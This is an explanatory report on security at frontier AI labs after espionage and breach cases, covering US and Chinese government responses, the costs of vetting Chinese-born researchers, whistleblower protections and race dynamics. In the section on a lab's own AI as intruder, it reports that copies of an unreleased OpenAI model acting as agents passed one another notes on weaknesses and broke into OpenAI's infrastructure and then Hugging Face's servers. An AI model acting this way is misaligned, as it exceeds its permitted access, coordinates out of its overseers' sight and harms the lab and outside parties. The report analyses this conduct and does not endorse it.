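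In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Officials can't have been reacting to Ding's case, because Google hadn't caught him yet. They probably weren't reacting to the OpenAI breach either, because the company hadn't told the FBI about it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes some continuity between these promises and the Trump administration's policy three years later.

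Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, in which it promised stronger security for more capable models. In May 2025 it applied a stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. In doing so, it followed a rule it had written before either case became public.

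Fear of theft had therefore already led to formal promises. The cases didn't create that fear, but they may have made labs and officials act sooner or go further.

### A former NSA director on OpenAI's board

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board on 13 June of that year. The New York Times revealed the forum breach three weeks later. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) mentioned the appointment near the top, so a reader could easily take it as a response to the breach.

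The breach could have influenced Nakasone's appointment even though it wasn't public yet. Executives had told the directors in 2023, and Aschenbrenner later sent some of them his memo about weak security. But the board changed almost completely after it briefly dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were directors both in April 2023 and when Nakasone joined, though the others may well have heard about the breach by then. The delay of more than a year is only weak evidence against a link, because Nakasone was running the NSA for most of it.

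OpenAI (2024) attributed the appointment to the growing power of its models. It said it needed to protect its training supercomputers, "sensitive model weights" and customers' data from increasingly sophisticated attackers, and cited no incident. This omission is only weak evidence that no incident prompted the appointment, since a company hiding a breach would be unlikely to mention it in a press release.

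OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to want a respected security expert. The Decoder's *OpenAI appoints former NSA director to board of directors as cybersecurity expert* notes that critics had been attacking the company's approach to AI safety for weeks. Nakasone's first assignment was the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up in May after dissolving its superalignment team. His appointment would have helped answer the critics even if nobody had ever hacked OpenAI.

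### OpenAI's locked rooms and "information tenting"

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened access to its offices and computers. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins) summarizes the changes. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter some areas. Under a policy called "information tenting", fewer employees could see sensitive information, such as new algorithms and products, and they could discuss it only in certain places. Under a "deny by default" rule, computers could not connect to outside networks without approval. OpenAI also strengthened physical security at its data centres and expanded its cybersecurity team.

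Wilkins admits that it is hard to tell what prompted all this and offers several possible causes:

- **DeepSeek.** It had released its R1 model about six months earlier, and OpenAI said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. The timing fits, but locked rooms don't stop distillation.
- **Meta.** It was offering OpenAI researchers signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Tenting limits what a departing employee can take to a competitor. But Meta's campaign had begun only weeks before the report, and a company usually needs longer than that to rebuild its offices.
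- **The Pentagon.** OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department about a month earlier. Defence work often comes with security requirements, although Wilkins doesn't identify any that would have required these changes.

Two of the known cases fit the new rules better. Tenting would have reduced what the 2023 hacker could read on the staff forum. Deny by default would make it harder for malware like the kind in the 2024 phishing emails to send stolen data out. But the forum breach was two years old when the rules came in, OpenAI said it had fixed the cause, and its filters had blocked the emails. The company may have drawn general lessons from both attacks, but it hasn't publicly tied the rules to either.

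OpenAI had extended the approach by November 2026. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that its offices now have "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for public and private meetings. It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI added after its staff found the hidden recorder that September. Such rules have limits, since the engineer accused in that case allegedly got into a room that was closed to him.

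### Former intelligence officers on the payroll

The clearest change at the labs is in hiring. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters there weren't enough experienced people to meet the demand.

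In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, and it told the Financial Times that it vets employees strictly. The Korea Daily reports that more than one Anthropic employee must authorize access to core datasets.

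OpenAI's security briefings now include stories of past espionage, such as Russian attempts to seduce American diplomats. AI companies also tell staff to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. This makes bribing a cleaner, a risk Dean raised, less worthwhile.

Revelio's numbers may overstate the growth in counterespionage work. Anthropic was advertising for a "threat-intelligence security engineer", a title that can describe someone who tracks criminals misusing the company's models. Both labs have also grown very quickly, so security may not be a bigger share of their work even though they have more security staff.

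The scandals of late 2026 came too late to explain most of this hiring, though news stories tend to present them together. OpenAI found the recorder at the end of September, and Huang left Nvidia in November. Unless the labs did most of their hiring in a few weeks, the increase was well under way by then. The jury's verdict against Ding came in January 2026, early enough that it could have influenced the hiring.

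But hiring in 2026 was about 2.4 times the 2025 figure at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither was Ding's victim and only OpenAI had found a bug. The numbers are small, so the match may be a coincidence, but a cause shared by both companies would explain it better than an incident at one of them. The obvious candidate is that their models had become much more valuable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks, which gave it a separate reason to hire. Its filing mentioned applicants with false identities, and that problem may have influenced whom it hired.

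### Anthropic's council and Meta's closed building

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic announced an 11-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members include former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber. Ma mentions both in the passage on counterintelligence hiring.

The council's stated purpose is to help Anthropic find uses for its models in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, deepen its partnerships with the government and develop industry standards, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Its membership fits that purpose, with two former senators and a former acting defence secretary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interprets the council as an attempt to secure Anthropic's position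 in a lucrative market. Cohen and Luber could also advise the company about spies, but nothing links the council to a theft.

Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter. Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. None of the known cases involved Meta, but it had spent heavily on hiring researchers from its competitors, so it had a commercial reason to keep what those researchers knew from spreading, even within the company.

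### What Washington did before 2026

President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made it US policy to protect American AI companies' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services, and to help the companies do so where necessary. Biden told intelligence officials to review how much priority they gave this threat and to identify the parts of the AI supply chain that foreign actors might disrupt or compromise.

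The memorandum came after Ding's indictment and after the public learned of the OpenAI breach, but it mentions neither. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for it before Google noticed anything wrong with Ding, so the government would have issued a memorandum even without his case. The indictment may have led officials to strengthen the passages on theft, but there is no public evidence that it did.

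President Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 has a similar aim. It recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It also recommends new technical standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. The plan doesn't mention the case against Ding, and Trump had ordered officials to write it in January 2025, two weeks before prosecutors added the espionage charges.

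Congress has acted mainly through the annual defence bill. In June 2025 members of the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have required the NSA to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from foreign theft. Congress didn't pass the bill separately, but put a similar instruction in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop the security framework that Mahmood later asked Congress to extend to all large developers.

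Neither clause binds a lab that doesn't sell to the Pentagon. Ding's indictment was public while Congress worked on these clauses, but legislators had been hearing more about DeepSeek, including at the May 2025 hearing on AI trade secrets.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. The September advisory from the NSA and other agencies put some of that commitment into practice. Distillation fairly clearly prompted the commitment. Ding's case had little to do with it, since the commitment would make just as much sense if he had never worked at Google.

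*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026 as a turn towards caution after the administration had given AI companies a fairly free hand. The first was an executive order on AI security, dated 2 June. One of its core aims is to protect American intellectual property from foreign theft, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It also sets up a voluntary programme in which the government can examine powerful models before their release. The order sets cybersecurity, insider-risk and confidentiality requirements for this early access, which is sensible because every additional person who handles a model could leak it.

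The order came four months after the jury convicted Ding and before the judge overturned the espionage counts, so the case could have helped make preventing theft one of the order's aims. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with the defence of military and civilian government computers. AI models were becoming much better at hacking, which gave officials a reason to worry about those computers that was unrelated to stolen secrets.

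By August the administration had written a framework for these reviews and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that labs would hold submitted models in high-security environments for 30 days and log access in detail, and that the company's employees might have only limited use of them. These measures are closer to how governments handle secrets than anything else Washington has asked of the labs. While the text stays private, outsiders can't check whether it is meant to guard against theft, dangerous models or both.

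*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 30 September that Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Good internal controls also help protect against theft, but audits and board oversight look more like a response to worries about the AI systems themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the bug

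After the arrest at OpenAI, officials used the case to support Trump's earlier decision to create a "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Trump had announced the force by 4 October, with Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. On 9 October, federal agents arrested the engineer accused of planting the recorder.

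Four days later, in the U.S. Justice Department's press release, Clayton said the situation showed why Trump's leadership in creating the force was "so important". FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American superintelligence technology "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities".

OpenAI's staff had found the recorder about four days before the announcement, so the White House could have heard about it in time. But officials are unlikely to have planned a body with such senior members in four days. The case didn't cause the force to exist, though it probably made the force easier to defend politically.

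### When a lab's own AI is the intruder

Labs got another reason to tighten security in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) recounts what two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August. In May the company was testing an unreleased model on tasks that should have been impossible within the rules of the test. Copies of the model, working as agents, left one another files describing weaknesses they had found. They broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and then, on 9 July, into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the second break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it.

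An AI agent with access to a lab's network can do much of what a disloyal employee can, and some of the same controls work against both. A lab can limit what each user or program may open, log what it does and block unapproved outside connections. When a lab adds such controls after July 2026, an outsider can't easily tell which threat it was responding to. Background checks and spy-awareness training are easier to interpret. They must be aimed at people, because an AI agent has no family or debts for a spy to exploit.

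On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. If he is right about his own reasons, it was not a direct response to Ding, the OpenAI bug or the runaway agents, although a year of such incidents could still have made him more cautious.

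Anthropic had much to improve in its security even without an incident. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Two of the richest labs therefore have about the level of security needed to stop someone like Ding, which is well short of state-grade security.

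### How strong is each link?

In the table, a strong link means officials publicly tied the measure to the case and the dates fit. A weak link means the case came first and could have contributed, but another cause explains the measure at least as well. No link means the measure addresses something else, or the people responsible had probably decided on it before they knew about the case.

| Measure | Date | Link to a case | Main reason for the grade |
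|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasone joins OpenAI's board | June 2024 | Weak, to the 2023 breach | The board knew, but OpenAI also faced criticism over safety |
| Biden's national security memorandum | October 2024 | Weak, to Ding and the breach | Biden ordered it before Google caught Ding |
| Anthropic's stricter security standard | May 2025 | No link | A 2023 company policy required it for more capable models |
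| OpenAI's access rules | Reported July 2025 | Weak, to the breach and the phishing | The rules fit both, but DeepSeek, rival employers and defence work are plausible causes |
| Trump's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Weak, to Ding | It names no case, and Trump ordered it before the espionage charges |
| Anthropic's advisory council | August 2025 | No link | Its stated job is to help Anthropic work with governments |
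| Clauses in the defence authorization act | December 2025 | Weak, to Ding | Legislators heard more about distillation |
| More counterintelligence staff at the labs | 2024 to 2026 | Weak, to Ding and false applicants | Hiring grew at a similar rate at two labs with different experiences |
| White House offer to share intelligence | 2026 | Strong, to distillation | Officials made the offer while accusing China of distillation |
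| Executive order on AI security | June 2026 | Weak, to Ding | Theft is one of its aims, but the White House stressed cyber defence |
| Voluntary accord with six companies | September 2026 | No link | It concerns audits and oversight of the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | No link | Clayton cited the OpenAI bug only after Trump had announced the force |
| Sanctions on Ding's company and its backers | October 2026 | Strong, to Ding | The government imposed them because of his theft |
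| Meta's closed building | Reported November 2026 | No link | No known case involved Meta, and it had commercial reasons |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | November 2026 | No link | Amodei said no incident prompted it |

The two changes strongly linked to the cases are both government measures, and neither makes a lab's own files harder to take. Some of the links graded weak for companies may be graded too low, because a company can react to a theft without telling anyone. Google, for example, very probably tightened its controls after it caught Ding, whether or not it said so.

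## What does closing a lab against spies cost?

Security rules that slow down thieves also affect innocent people. Suspicion of spying falls heavily on researchers from China, who do much of the leading AI research in the United States. Rules against leaks can also keep outsiders from learning about a safety problem, and a country that closes its labs may give other countries a reason to close theirs.

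### How much American AI depends on researchers from China

The Economist traced the education of researchers who presented papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. Of those at American institutions, roughly 35 per cent had a first degree from China, about as many as from the United States. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) describes a memo listing the first researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, all of them immigrants. The table compares these groups with two others.

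| Group | Ties to China |
|---|---|
| Top AI researchers at US organizations, 2022 | 38 per cent had graduated from Chinese universities |
| NeurIPS authors at US institutions, 2025 | About 35 per cent had a Chinese first degree |
| First 11 researchers named for Meta's lab, 2025 | Seven were born in China |
| 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution |

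The GPT-5 figure, which The Economist also compiled, includes marketing and design staff, so the share among OpenAI's researchers may be higher. The NeurIPS figure may be too high for frontier labs, because those labs publish less and Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion.

Most of these researchers stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at US institutions, ten worked at Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which US agencies later accused of distilling American models.

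Fewer new researchers are coming to America from China. According to The Economist, about a third of the 2019 NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities had stayed in China, compared with 68 per cent of those in 2025. Chinese universities and salaries have improved, so suspicion in America explains only part of the change.

Sheehan said in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that nobody can know how many researchers are spies. But Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, he said, and he found it hard to imagine thefts worth as much as that work. This is a strong argument against excluding all of them, but a weak one against monitoring files more closely, since a lab could do that and keep nearly everyone.

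### What US law lets a lab do

American employers generally can't hire or fire people on the basis of national origin, according to JD Supra. But export rules may require a company to get government permission before sharing certain technical information and source code with some foreign employees, even inside the United States. Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration Related Discrimination* (2023) lists citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as exempt from this requirement. A Chinese-born engineer with a green card can therefore see the same controlled files as a colleague born in Ohio.

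Companies sometimes cite the export rules as a reason to hire only citizens. The Justice Department (2024) tells employers that the rules contain no hiring requirements. A settlement with the department required General Motors to stop making permanent residents show a foreign passport as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review. Temporary visa holders have less protection, and a lab may need a licence before showing them controlled work.

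Government control could remove much of this protection. Civil-rights law makes an exception for jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or presidential order, and the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. If Congress required clearances at frontier labs, as Aschenbrenner's plan implies, many of their current researchers would be ineligible.

Just Security relays a report that members of the Trump administration suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June 2026 executive order after the industry objected. Later that month, the government briefly placed export controls on some of Anthropic's models, which revived the industry's fears. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration in a letter how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees "who pose no real risk", according to Fortune (2026).

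### The record of the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China's government. It ended the programme in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

*Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) reports that prosecutors charged 148 people under the programme. Only 19 of the 77 cases that MIT Technology Review examined in 2021 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, cited this count in his June 2026 evidence to the House select committee on China (*Testimony of John C. Yang*, 2026). He described the vast majority of the cases as paperwork disputes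 over research integrity. That is probably an overstatement, because the programme also covered hacking and illegal exports.

The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021 for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications. His lab closed and his research group dispersed. The government dropped all the charges a year later.

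Kim (2018) found in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* that people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The increase could reflect bias, more theft for China's benefit, or both. The case outcomes are harder to explain without bias. Yang cites a finding that Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or admit only a false statement and get probation. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should have failed at similar rates. However, Kim inferred ancestry from names, so he will have misclassified some people.

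*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities just before and after the programme ended. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers who ran the survey warn that people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

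Scientists who consider leaving may not leave. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on scientific papers to estimate how many scientists returned to China each year. By 2018 the number was three to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in every field except the life sciences. The trend therefore began well before the programme, which may have accelerated it. The researchers stress that very few scientists have returned compared with the number who stayed.

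Scientists who stayed also appear to have done less research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines a separate set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after those investigations began. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost their funding for several years.

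Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, found "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the initiative uncovered justified the harm it caused. Supporters of tighter security can reply that prosecutions may deter thefts nobody hears about, and that most of this evidence concerns university scientists and grant forms, not engineers with access to a company's secrets. Both replies are fair, but a lab that investigated its Chinese-born staff more than other staff could cause the same fear.

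### Vetting people by conduct and access

Yang accepted that Chinese espionage is real and asked Congress to aim its response more carefully. He wanted investigators to begin with "specific, articulable evidence of conduct", not with ancestry or a mere link to China. He also wanted scientists to have a chance to correct honest mistakes on forms, and agencies to publish how many investigations they open, how many they close without charges and how many cases they win. Publishing those figures would help both sides by showing whether suspicion was usually justified. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, agreed that policy must distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans.

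ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) calls for stronger measures against what it describes as an "elaborate espionage ecosystem", but accepts that the movement of talent can be beneficial. A group of Republican senators goes much further. According to New Kerala, they argue that no vetting of Chinese nationals at US national laboratories can be enough, because Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people overseas. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work at the laboratories in fiscal year 2024.

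The senators are right that an honest person can pass a background check and later come under pressure because of a parent in Shanghai. But excluding everyone who might face such pressure would do a lot of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, 350 of them from China, and that five of those 350 are spies. Excluding the whole group would remove the five spies and 345 innocent people, some of whom would take their skills to a competitor. It would not stop a thief from anywhere else, such as Peter Williams, who sold stolen hacking tools to a Russian broker.

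Controls based on conduct and access, such as need-to-know limits and alerts for unusual copying, apply to everyone whatever their nationality. A lab can reserve deeper checks for staff who handle the most sensitive work. It can also promise to help, rather than dismiss, employees who report pressure from a foreign government, because people will hide it if they expect to lose their jobs.

Ding's case supports this approach. Google hired him three years before he began copying files, so a check when he joined would not have found the conduct he was later convicted of, but closer monitoring of his uploads probably would have.

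Leading technology companies, including OpenAI, had already begun stricter checks on staff and applicants, according to Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum offered willing AI companies government help with vetting, according to Just Security. That help could make checks more accurate, because officials have intelligence that employers lack. But it could also spread the errors of the China Initiative to private companies if officials pass on suspicions that an employee can't see or challenge.

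### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organization.

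The three safety researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

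Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

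The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce the rule without meaning to silence anyone. Outsiders would need to know what the three shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety, but none of that is public.

OpenAI announced the dismissals about a day after its staff found the hidden recorder, but nobody has publicly connected the two events. The company had already finished investigating the researchers by then. The better comparison is with Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI also dismissed over material he had shared with outside researchers.

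The researchers said they feared that the handling of their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably be overly cautious, and may tell an evaluator less than the company would have permitted.

Defenders of strict rules can answer that every outsider with confidential information is another target for spies. A small non-profit is unlikely to have a frontier lab's defences, so a lab has good reason to control what it sends there. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep a promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company, which could reduce the conflict because monitors who read documents on site don't need copies elsewhere. They would still need some freedom to publish what they found, and someone other than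 the managers they were criticizing would have to settle disputes over what was secret.

### What whistleblower law protects

US law protects some disclosures of secrets, depending largely on who receives them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

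California's SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. None of these laws explicitly protects warnings given to a private evaluator such as METR. The researchers may have little protection if OpenAI dismissed them only for what they told METR. They would have a stronger case if they could show that the company was punishing them for warnings they had given their managers or the state.

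An employee at an ordinary company who tells an outside evaluator too much risks being fired or sued. If the government classified the research, the same conversation could be a crime, and the employee would have to take concerns to official channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Those channels can work, but independent researchers and the public would depend on what officials chose to release.

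### China's own restrictions

China has been limiting its AI researchers' travel since at least early 2025. *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (2026) cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. China later barred the two co-founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's $2 billion sale to Meta.

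DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports soon after the company released R1 in January 2025. By May 2026 other private companies were asking top engineers to do the same, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The official justification is that their work could give them access to state or commercial secrets. Some Americans propose similar travel limits for their own labs. Such limits make it harder for engineers to meet foreign colleagues and compare safety methods.

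On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

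There is no public evidence that the Ding case or the OpenAI breach caused any of these measures. The draft came three days before Washington sanctioned Ding's company, so it was not a response to the sanctions unless Beijing knew about them in advance. It came five weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but governments usually need longer than that to prepare a list of 23 technologies. DeepSeek's success, the attempted sale of Manus, and years of American limits on chip sales gave Beijing other reasons to hold on to its technology.

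American law enforcement probably influenced the travel advice. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials feared the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, which they believed had happened in 2018 when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. That case involved fraud and sanctions rather than AI theft, but it suggests that prosecutions can encourage closure in China even when prosecutors don't intend it.

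Closure in China would also hurt some Americans. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many US start-ups build on open Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen because these models are cheap and perform well. The October draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so these companies may keep their access, but they would depend on Chinese officials for it.

### Does weak security make an AI race more dangerous?

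People who favour tight security argue that theft makes developers less careful. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says a developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety. For example, a lab six months ahead of its closest rival can take four months to fix a dangerous fault and still finish first. If the rival steals methods worth five months of progress, the lab's lead shrinks to one month, and it must release the model with the fault or fall behind.

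*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of this argument with a mathematical model. Each team in the model can move faster by taking less care, and the winner's carelessness determines the chance of disaster. Teams take greater risks when skill matters less to who wins, which is roughly what happens when a theft closes the gap between them. But secrecy can sometimes make the race in the model safer, because teams that know more about one another's abilities may see that the contest is close and cut corners to win.

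The argument depends on how the leading lab uses its time. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run suggests that some labs will use part of a lead for safety. But an American lab's closest competitor is often another American lab, so keeping secrets from China may not give the lab more time unless American labs agree to slow down together.

China can also catch up without stealing. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. If a rival is making most of its own progress, even perfect security preserves only part of a lead. Strict secrecy can also delay safety work if a lab withholds methods that would make everyone's models safer. A lab can publish those methods while protecting the ones that mainly make models more capable, though some methods improve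 both safety and capability.

The drawbacks also depend on the kind of security. A limit on how fast data can leave a server protects model weights without excluding anyone by nationality, and a rival has little reason to see it as a threat. A guarded government project might protect more secrets, but it could also lead China to speed up its own AI development or, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, to attempt sabotage. Developers would then use the time that better security was supposed to give them for safety work to race China instead.
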